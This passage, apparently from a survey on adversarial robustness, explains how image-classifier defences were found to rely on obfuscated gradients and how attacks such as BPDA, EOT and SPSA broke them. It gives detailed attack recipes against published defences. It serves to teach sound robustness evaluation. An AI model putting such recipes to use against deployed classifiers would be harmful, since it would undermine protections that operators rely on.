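The networks that Papernot and colleagues trained on one-step attacks illustrate the black-box comparison. At an attack budget of 0.4, the network trained with a budget of 0.15 misclassified 43% of images from the direct attack and 71% of those prepared on a substitute model, which indicates gradient masking. The direct attack did better against the network trained with a budget of 0.3, which misclassified 30% of images from the direct attack and 10% of those prepared on a substitute.

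Carlini and colleagues advise making this comparison image by image. An average can hide images on which only the black-box attack works, and those images may show why the gradient fails. They also point out that black-box attacks can fail. Attacks that use the model's probabilities do badly if the defence rounds its outputs, and existing gradient-free attacks do badly against randomised defences. We therefore learn little about a randomised defence when a black-box attack does no better than PGD against it.

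A budget of 0.5 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough for an unbounded attack because the attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. No classifier can then beat random guessing, which is 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero. The plot also shows whether accuracy rises with the budget at any point, as it did for one network in *Busting the Paper Ballot*.

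Some warnings appear even for adversarially trained networks. Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded attacks on ten test images for each of five RobustBench classifiers. The attacks failed on two to five images per classifier. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the published evaluations are unreliable. The failures show that the attacks can get stuck, but not how many adversarial examples the attacks miss at the normal budget of 8/255.

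### Passing the five checks does not rule out masking

Many researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence does not rely on obfuscated gradients. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes such checks as a requirement for papers on random defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) continues the practice and cites how robust accuracy responds to stronger attacks as further evidence against obfuscation.

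*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample, parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns how strong to make it. PNI's inventors had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes with and without this noise. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, first normally and then with EOT over 25 draws. These are the results for noise in the weights at a budget of 4/255.

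| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | not needed |
| One noise strength per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| One per channel | 82.54% | 72.68% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| One per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

A network with one noise strength per channel seems 9.4 percentage points more robust than the same network without noise under normal PGD, but is 8.3 points less robust under PGD with EOT. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks in all, including six based on a different type of architecture, the transformer. Every one did better than its noise-free counterpart under normal PGD and worse under PGD with EOT. The noisy networks remained partly robust because of their adversarial training, not the noise.

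Popovic and colleagues did not repeat all five checks on their own networks, and instead cited the PNI paper for the claim that the defence passes them. Their figures do confirm that one sign of misleading gradients is absent, since PGD beat FGSM on every network.

PNI probably passes because its noise weakens PGD without stopping it. The random errors partly cancel over ten steps, so PGD still beats a single step and still benefits from a larger budget. The five signs appear when an attack breaks down badly, but they may not appear when an attack works reasonably well and could work much better.

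Athalye and colleagues wrote that the five signs "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients". Carlini and colleagues later included all five in a longer checklist and called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the test, but accept that this would still not catch every case. Seeing any of the signs is good evidence of a problem with the attack, but the absence of all five is only weak evidence that the defence works.

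### Testing the gradient and the attack

Other checks examine the gradient directly. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of a defence based on image compression with random noise. The attack worked about as well as before, so the original gradient contained almost no useful information.

*DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed gradient with the actual change in the loss. For a random direction v and a small distance η, the two sides of

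v · ∇ₓ L(x, y) ≈ [L(x + ηv, y) − L(x − ηv, y)] / (2η)

should nearly agree. The choice of η matters. In the original rounding example, the computed gradient of the score at 0.62 is zero. With η = 0.01, the measured slope is also zero, because 0.61 and 0.63 both round to 0.6, so the check finds nothing wrong. With η = 0.05, the inputs 0.57 and 0.67 round to 0.6 and 0.7, and the slope is 10. *DRIFT* used distances from 0.0001 to 0.01. Agreement at such short distances shows that the gradient is locally correct, but not that it leads to an adversarial example further away.

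Pintor and colleagues automated six checks on the attack. One detects gradients that are zero or unavailable, and another measures how much the loss varies among 100 points very close to the image. The other four detect attacks that stopped while still improving, fooled a substitute model but not the real defence, failed even with no limit on how much they could change the image, or found an adversarial example but returned a different image. They found this last error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, which returned the final image even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. None of the six checks flagged a problem for an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy or an adversarially trained one with 48%. *Auto-ART* (2026) combines three signals, including the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and reports that together they detect masking better than any one alone.

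In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test an attack by giving it, for each test image, a problem with a known solution.

1. Sample random points well inside the perturbation budget, and others at its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another.
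3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the image if it does not. Every edge point is now an adversarial example for the original image.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the modified network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack used, to find out how hard the problem is.

If the attack often fails, it is too weak to support a claim about the defence. For a defence with a detector, the edge points must also pass the detector. The researchers then run a reversed version of the test, in which the attack must find points that the detector rejects, because an attack that ignores the detector could pass the first version.

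Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of these 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. A failed test means that the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence, which may still be robust. An attack that passes may still miss adversarial examples in the original network, because the planted ones could be easier to find. The test also has to be adapted for classifiers that do not end in a linear layer, which may be impossible for some designs.

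## What the 2018 test of nine defences found

The main evidence that obfuscated gradients were common comes from a single conference, the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In a talk on their study, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers at the conference. They tested the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The papers they left out included two certified defences, which come with a proof, and ensemble adversarial training, whose inventors claimed protection only against black-box attacks.

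Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under the threat model in its paper. The attacker had white-box access but did not know the random numbers that the defence drew. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the full test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images, and an attack succeeded only if the classifier output a randomly chosen target class. Attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps.

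The researchers rebuilt the defences and first reproduced the published results against the original attacks. They later showed their own results to the defences' developers.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. For the CIFAR-10 defences and random resizing, the test used an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 8/255. It used ℓ2 budgets for input transformations and Defense-GAN.

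| Defence | Mechanism | Original result | New attack | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | 50% alone, 80% with adversarial training | BPDA | 0% alone, 30% with adversarial training |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | 46% | BPDA | 9% |
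| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Over 60% for the best | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (CIFAR-10) | Detects attacks from distances to neighbouring images | Designers' own adaptive attack never succeeded | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (CIFAR-10) | Switches off units at random | Held up against one-step attacks | EOT | 0% |
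| Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Replaces the image with a generator's closest match | 96% | BPDA | 55% |

### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on the nearly linear behaviour of networks. In *Thermometer Encoding* (2018), Buckman, Roy and colleagues tried to break that linearity at the input. With ten levels, their method turns each pixel value into ten digits, and digit k is 1 if the value is above k/10. Both 0.66 and 0.67 become 1111110000. Because small changes in a pixel usually leave its digits unchanged, the derivative of the encoding is zero almost everywhere.

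PGD cannot run directly on these digits, so the designers built their own attack and also used it, with seven steps, for adversarial training. Against this attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 50% with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. Had it held up, the 80% would have been far above the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network. But in the designers' own results, adversarial examples prepared on an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the 80% to 67%. This was a warning sign, because it meant a black-box attack was more effective than their white-box one.

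Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding on the forward pass and replaced digit k on the backward pass with

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding each number up gives the real code. (The paper uses "floor", which means rounding down and would turn every digit into 0.) The stand-in has a slope of 1 wherever the real digit is 1, so the attacker has a gradient to follow.

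Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. With adversarial training, it fell to 30%, compared with nearly 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against the designers' weaker attack and was not robust to a stronger one. The 30% therefore results from the weak training attack as well as the encoding, but the defence as published was still less robust than adversarial training alone.

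### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, added two random steps before an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The defence resizes each 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a blank 331 by 331 square. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image, and a perturbation tuned to one should lose its effect on the others.

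The defence needed no retraining and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 2.7 percentage points. When an attacker ignored the random steps and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the undefended Inception v3 network, the defended network still labelled 96.9% of the images correctly. Combined with ensemble adversarial training, the defence came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no access to the defences.

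The strongest attack that Xie and colleagues tried targeted a small, fixed set of versions and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack on all the versions "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

EOT does not need all 12,528 versions, however, because it samples a few new ones at each step, whereas the earlier attack had tuned the perturbation to a fixed set. Athalye and colleagues made the classifier assign every image to the class they had chosen, and cut accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defence got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

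### PixelDefend

Song, Kim and colleagues built PixelDefend on PixelCNN, a model that estimates an image's probability pixel by pixel. They argued that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions of the training distribution. PixelDefend searches near each input for a more probable image and passes it to the classifier, an approach now called purification. Song, Kim and colleagues reported 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier.

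The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the complete defence because differentiating through its long search would take too much computation and make the gradient vanish. BPDA avoids this by replacing the search with the identity function when computing the gradient, and it lowered accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

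Athalye and colleagues had used a newer version of PixelCNN in their copy of the defence, which could have affected the result. But Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, got almost the same figure, 10%, with an attack that does not use the defence's gradient.

### Input transformations and LID

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) tried to remove perturbations from images before classifying them. They compared five methods: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation (dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly) and image quilting (rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean images). The best method gave over 60% accuracy against the attacks they tried. Their white-box attacks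 failed, and they attributed this to the attacker not knowing the defence's random choices.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity function against colour reduction and JPEG, and both together against the two methods that are random and non-differentiable. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. Guo and colleagues replied that the defence may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full information about the quilting process. This is possible, but it concerns a weaker attacker. MagNet had relied on a similar secret, and attackers defeated it by training their own copies.

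Ma, Li and colleagues used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to tell adversarial examples from normal images. LID depends on how quickly the distance grows from an image's nearest neighbour to its k-th nearest. With rᵢ for the distance to the i-th neighbour,

LID = −1 / [ average over i = 1 to k of ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]

LID is about 1.4 if the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 7.1 if they are at 3, 3.5 and 4. Ma and colleagues found higher LID values for adversarial examples and trained a detector on the values from every layer of the network.

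They also tried an attack that lowered LID while fooling the classifier, and it never succeeded. The attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, so its failure was a warning sign. Its gradient pulled each image towards its current neighbours, but the neighbours changed as the image moved. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier misread with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them, compared with 98% of clean images. The paper's main table gives 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, but its appendix gives 2% at 0.015. This inconsistency does not affect the conclusion.

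The paper records that Ma and colleagues told the attackers they had never intended LID as a defence. The result is therefore better evidence against using LID as a detector than against anything its inventors had claimed.

### An erratum on stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) makes random draws from the units in each layer, favouring those with large outputs, and sets any unit it never draws to zero. If a unit contributes a share p of the layer's total output, it survives r draws with probability

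1 − (1 − p)ʳ

SAP divides each surviving output by its probability of surviving, which keeps the average unchanged. Suppose four units output 4, 3, 2 and 1. The last has a 0.1 share of the total, so it has about a 34% chance of surviving after four draws. If it does, its output rises from 1 to about 2.9.

SAP's designers had tested it with a single gradient step, which is a weak test of a randomised network. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a numerical fault caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. They reported 9% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

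The attackers had attacked a faulty copy of SAP. SAP's first author and one of the attackers later published a correction together, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). The real SAP averages its output over many passes, but Carlini's version did not. To keep clean accuracy at about 83% without the averaging, Carlini had doubled the number of draws, so the copy pruned much less than the real defence. In the example above, eight draws instead of four would raise the last unit's chance of survival from 34% to 57%.

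The 2018 attack mostly failed against a correct version of the pruning defence that averaged 100 passes. Even with over 10,000 steps, it reached the chosen class less than half the time. Adversarial examples prepared on the undefended network reached it 70% of the time, which suggested gradient masking. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA in another way, keeping the pruning on the forward pass but leaving it out of the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

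The verdict on SAP was right, but the 2018 experiment did not justify it. Dhillon and Carlini write that the need for a different number of draws should have exposed the mistake at the time. They found it only because both groups had published their code. Anyone who attacks a rebuilt defence should first check that it reaches the published clean accuracy with the published settings.

### Defense-GAN

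Defense-GAN is similar to PixelDefend, but uses a generator that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture of a digit. To classify an image, it runs gradient descent from several random starting points to find the z whose picture is closest to the image, then classifies that picture. Its designers attacked it by differentiating through this whole search. With no limit on the perturbation, they fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time and the weakest 30%, which again indicates that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

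Athalye and colleagues first attacked Defense-GAN by searching among the generator's own pictures, but this worked only on an idealised version of the defence. The attack required perturbations with an average ℓ2 norm of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Against the real defence, BPDA reduced accuracy to 55%. In an early version of their paper, they had listed Defense-GAN at 0%, the figure for a perfect search. In the published version, they replaced that figure with this result and described the defence as partially broken.

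The paper gives the perturbation budget as 0.0051 per pixel, which is a norm of about 4 over 784 pixels. Carlini and Wagner thought people begin to notice changes at roughly that size. Defense-GAN still classified more than half of the images correctly under perturbations almost three times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network, so the 2018 test weakened its claim but did not refute it.

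In their talk, Athalye and colleagues offered Defense-GAN as a challenge to other attackers. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, solved it in a 2019 revision of their paper. They also searched among the generator's pictures, but added random noise to each picture G(z) before classifying it and averaged the loss over the noise:

maximise over z: average over noise of L(G(z) + noise, y), keeping G(z) within the budget

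This favours pictures for which very similar pictures also fool the classifier, so it matters less if Defense-GAN's search ends on a slightly different one. Accuracy fell to 3% within the same budget, or to 5% with the settings Defense-GAN's designers recommended.

### The two defences whose claims held

Athalye and colleagues could not substantially reduce the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for adversarial training. Gradient attacks succeeded about as often as claimed, leaving the CIFAR-10 network with 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Mądry and colleagues' paper already included tests for all five warning signs. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that others had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training on ℓ∞ perturbations gave only limited protection under other norms.

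Cascade adversarial training also kept its claimed accuracy, but that accuracy was much lower. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay train one network, use an iterative attack on it to make adversarial examples, and add these to the training data of a second network, which otherwise trains on one-step examples. A penalty also keeps the second network's logits for clean and attacked images close. Its accuracy was 15% at a budget of 0.015 (the text of the paper gives 16%), compared with over 70% for the network of Mądry and colleagues at the same budget.

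The claim for cascade training held because its designers had run Carlini and Wagner's attack and reported the poor result. Surviving the test therefore shows that a paper's figure was accurate, but it is little evidence that the defence is strong.

Goodfellow, who had helped design thermometer encoding, soon took the results into account. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), he, Kannan and Kurakin accepted that Athalye and colleagues had broken several defences. They built on the method of Mądry and colleagues because it had "withstood intense scrutiny".

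### The same pattern with different attacks

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions separately, and were finishing their paper when the ICLR test appeared. They start from the gap between how badly a classifier can do and how badly one particular attack makes it do:

obscurity = loss under the worst allowed perturbation − loss under the attack used

Nobody can measure obscurity exactly, but if a better attack raises the loss, the obscurity under the original attack was at least as large as the increase. One can also judge from the design whether obscurity is likely by asking whether the attack would have found any adversarial examples that existed.

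For defences without a usable gradient, they used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates the whole gradient from two measurements of the loss. The attacker chooses +1 or −1 at random for every pixel value, giving a direction v, moves the image a distance δ along v and then the same distance against it, and compares the losses:

estimated slope for value j = [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / (2δvⱼ)

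If the true slopes for two pixel values are 3 and 1, the direction (1, 1) gives estimates of 4 and 4, and (1, −1) gives 2 and −2. Each pair is wrong, but they average to the true slopes, so the attacker averages the estimates from many directions before each step. Because δ is not vanishingly small, the method can also detect the jumps in a rounded function.

The table gives accuracy on the original type of test and under a stronger attack. On the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the attack budgets are 8 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet.

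| Defence | Original type of test | Stronger or alternative attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 75% | 10% (SPSA) |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% (SPSA) |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 36% | 1% (new random draws at each step) |
| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% (PGD on the complete defence) |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47% (PGD) | 51% (SPSA) |

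The high-level guided denoiser, which was not among the nine ICLR defences, had won the 2017 competition in which random resizing came second. It cleans each image with a network trained to keep the classifier's logits close to those for the original image. Its gradient was usable, but its designers' "white-box" test had only generated attack images against the undefended classifier and then tried them on the defended one. An ordinary PGD attack on the denoiser and classifier together broke it. Obfuscated gradients therefore do not explain every failure of the period, because some defences had never been tested with a direct attack.

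Uesato and colleagues had suspected from their designs that the other four defences masked gradients, but they had not suspected adversarial training. They ran SPSA on it anyway, and found that only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. Because SPSA does not rely on the gradient, this is good evidence that the 47% was not an effect of masking, though Uesato and colleagues still described the evidence as "far from conclusive".

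### How far the results reach

The attackers estimated that most of the ICLR papers devoted about half of their space to evaluation, so carelessness does not explain the seven failures. Yet the original results for thermometer encoding, LID and Defense-GAN each contained a warning sign that the designers had not acted on. The other evaluations had mostly relied on one-step attacks, transferred attacks or a fixed set of random choices. In the same talk, Athalye and colleagues concluded that an evaluation should try, and fail, to show that the defence is wrong.

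The test does not give a general failure rate for defences, because it covered only one conference and left out defences with proofs. It also does not rank the nine, because a result on MNIST cannot be compared directly with one on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues usually attacked the parts of a defence separately and did not test it with adversarial training added. They justified this by citing work by He and colleagues on combining weak defences. They did test thermometer encoding and PixelDefend with adversarial training, and the combinations were either worse than adversarial training alone or no better.

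The test shows that a capable group with new tools could not improve much on existing attacks against the network of Mądry and colleagues. That is weaker than a proof, and Athalye and colleagues treated it that way by offering the network as a second open challenge alongside Defense-GAN. Defense-GAN's accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 3% within about a year, whereas later attacks on the public CIFAR-10 challenge network lowered its accuracy by only about a point.

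### Whether a slower attack is a kind of robustness

Several of the broken defences did slow attacks down, and their designers counted this as an advantage. Xie and colleagues relied on the number of random versions of each image, and PixelDefend's designers relied on the computation needed to differentiate a long search. Cryptography relies on attacks needing too much computation to be practical, and Mądry and colleagues had also appealed to this precedent.

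Athalye and colleagues reject the time an attack takes as a measure of robustness. They consider it meaningless to limit an attacker artificially to, say, fewer than several thousand steps. A defence is no more robust, they write, if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work of trying every key, so a designer can put that attack out of reach with little extra computation. The defences in the ICLR test added no comparable difficulty. Even 50,000 steps of the attack on the idealised Defense-GAN took less than a minute per image. PixelDefend also requires the defender to run a search on every image, while the attacker does extra work only on the images worth attacking.

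Estimates of how much computation an attack needs are also unreliable, because they assume the best attack known at the time. Xie and colleagues thought an attack on all their random versions would be impractical, but averaging over samples made it feasible. SPSA took a lot of computation against PixelDefend because each estimate of the gradient required many runs of PixelDefend's search, whereas BPDA needs only one run per gradient. Uesato and colleagues classed PixelDefend's heavy computation as a form of obscurity, and suspected that a longer attack would find still more adversarial examples.

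They also point out that a classifier that is slow to attack is slow to test, so its owner may not learn of a serious weakness before using it. Adversarial training also becomes impractical, because it needs a fast attack at every update and gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient than PGD.

The objection is stronger when a system's weights stay secret and its operator limits queries, because extra queries can then expose an attacker or use up the allowance. Athalye and colleagues allow a threat model to specify whether the attacker may query the system, and in their talk they said only that making the attacker think more is "not (usually)" progress. A designer who depends on a query limit should state it in the threat model and report accuracy without it, since the limit no longer protects the system if the weights leak or the attacker trains a good enough substitute.

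## How to design an attack for a particular defence

After 2018, researchers who proposed a defence usually tried to break it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that almost no defences were tested with an adaptive attack in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They attacked 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences and broke or substantially weakened every one.

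Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defences. BPDA and EOT were already well known, but designers had often tested their defences with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers encouraged this by presenting only the final, successful attack, so they also described their reasoning and their failed attempts. The designers of 12 of the defences confirmed the results, and the designers of the other did not reply.

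The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, unless it says otherwise.

| Defence | Idea | Under earlier attacks | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 13.1% alone, 50.0% with adversarial training | 0% and 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Detects images whose logits change under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
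| Generative classifier | Scores each class by reconstructing the image and label | Above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform (MNIST) | Compresses the image first | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Half the images need fewer than 15 changed pixels |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to place each class near a fixed point | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Each network predicts one digit of a code for the class | 57% | Under 5% |
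| Ensemble diversity (budget 0.01) | Trains several networks to differ on the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency (speech) | Compares the transcripts of part and all of a recording | Unlimited attacks sometimes failed | Always fooled, with 12% more distortion than without the defence |
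| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others and averages the outputs | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% alone, 50% with adversarial training | 15% and 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a robust detector for each class | 30% or 55%, depending on the version | 11% or 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Detects labels that are unstable under noise or hard to change | Attacks succeeded 8.5% to 32% of the time in one test | 0%, with no attacks detected |

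### Read the code

The error-correcting defence kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, although no classifier can beat random guessing there. Its designers saw evidence against gradient masking in the same results, because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew. The problem was numerical instability. The code passed each network's output through an S-shaped function, a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the S-shaped function and the first logarithm, switched to Carlini and Wagner's loss, and brought accuracy below 20%. They got it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and counting any success during the attack.

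Odd results can help locate the flaw in an attack. Against the defence in Turning a Weakness into a Strength, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and 32% with Carlini and Wagner's, although success rates with the two losses usually differ by only a few points. The designers' version of PGD left out the step that takes the gradient's sign. A cross-entropy gradient can be as large as 1 when the network is unsure and below 0.00001 when it is confident, so without that step the attack barely changed images the network classified confidently.

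The code can also settle what a paper leaves unclear. "Mixup Inference" describes its adaptive attack in two ways, and the code used the weaker one, which ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. Averaging failed attacks rarely produces a good one. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the network's outputs over the random blends at every PGD step.

Attacking a defence takes much longer when its code is unpublished, because the attacker must first rebuild it. Carlini and colleagues report that the team behind the 2018 test spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

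### Find the part that decides the label

A complicated defence may depend on only one of its parts. The generative classifier runs three networks for every class and adds four terms to get a score. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms across classes and found that only one, the cross-entropy of the reconstructed label, varied much. Running PGD on that term alone, with 100 random draws instead of the defence's ten, brought accuracy below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

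The defence also had a detector, which caught 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the classifier used the inner features of an ordinary pretrained network. The attackers changed each image until its features matched those of a real image from another class, which fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

An attack that focuses on one part of a defence still has to include the rest. The designers of the Fourier defence had attacked the classifier without the compression step, then compressed the resulting images. Every operation in the compression had a usable gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression in a library that computes gradients automatically and ran a standard attack on the whole defence. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

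### Choose a loss whose maximum means success

A loss is consistent if raising it always makes the attack stronger, so that its maximum is a successful attack. One version of asymmetrical adversarial training gives an image the class whose detector has the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low. With hᵢ for the score of class i and y for the true class, its designers maximised

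max over i ≠ y of hᵢ(x′)

Suppose an attack tries to maximise a loss equal to the best wrong class's score. If the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, raising both by 4 increases the loss from 3 to 7 but leaves the label unchanged. Even a perfect optimiser could produce this result. Obfuscated gradients are a different problem, because they make a loss hard to optimise even when it measures the right thing.

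Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong class t and maximised

hₜ(x′) − max over i ≠ t of hᵢ(x′)

until class t led by a small margin. They then raised hₜ alone, so that the defence would not reject the image. They repeated this for every wrong class, with 100 PGD steps each, and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. Doubling the steps and using ten restarts gained only one more point, which is one reason they doubted that a better attack would lower it much further.

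An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR classifies images by majority vote among three networks, but Tramèr and colleagues based their loss on the average of the networks' probabilities. If there were only two classes and the networks gave the wrong one probabilities of 0.98, 0.40 and 0.40, the average would be 0.59, but the right class would still win the vote. Tramèr's team knew about this flaw but tried the simple loss first, and 100 steps of PGD cut EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

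### Optimise until more effort stops helping

The attack on ensemble diversity mostly ran standard methods for more steps than the defence's designers, who had run PGD and two very similar attacks for ten steps each.

| Cumulative change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Three times the step size | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
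| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps made no difference. A different attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the network already misclassifies, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original image.

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. At a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps when each step changes a pixel value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. Black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries.

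### Simplify the attack when it fails

When an attack fails, the attacker may be tempted to add another term to the loss. Turning a Weakness into a Strength tested its own defence with a four-term loss that had only one adjustable weight. The paper's detector rejects an image if noise changes the prediction much, or if PGD needs too many steps to change the label. An adversarial example therefore has to be classified confidently enough to withstand noise but lie close enough to another class for PGD to change its label quickly.

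Tramèr and colleagues replaced the four terms with a search along a line:

1. Run 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a confident adversarial example.
2. Take the point halfway between it and the original image.
3. If the point withstands noise but its label is too hard to change, move towards the original. If noise disturbs it but its label is easy to change, move back towards the adversarial example.
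4. Keep halving the interval until both checks pass. If a point fails both checks, start again with a new adversarial example.

(The paper's written rule for updating the interval reverses the two directions.) The search reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector detected none of the adversarial images. A simple attack is also easier to fix because it can fail for fewer reasons.

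### Case one: k-Winners-Take-All

Most defences that obfuscate gradients do so by accident, but k-Winners-Take-All was designed to do it. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the outputs 5, 3, 2.9 and 1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 3.1, they become 5, 0, 3.1 and 0. Later layers then receive a very different input, so the prediction can change abruptly.

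The designers ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps and tried transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues disagree. In their experience, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient was correct within one flat stretch but gave no information about the next jump.

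Tramèr and colleagues therefore had to measure the slope of the loss over a wider region. They estimated it at each step by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, in pairs that moved the image in opposite directions. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

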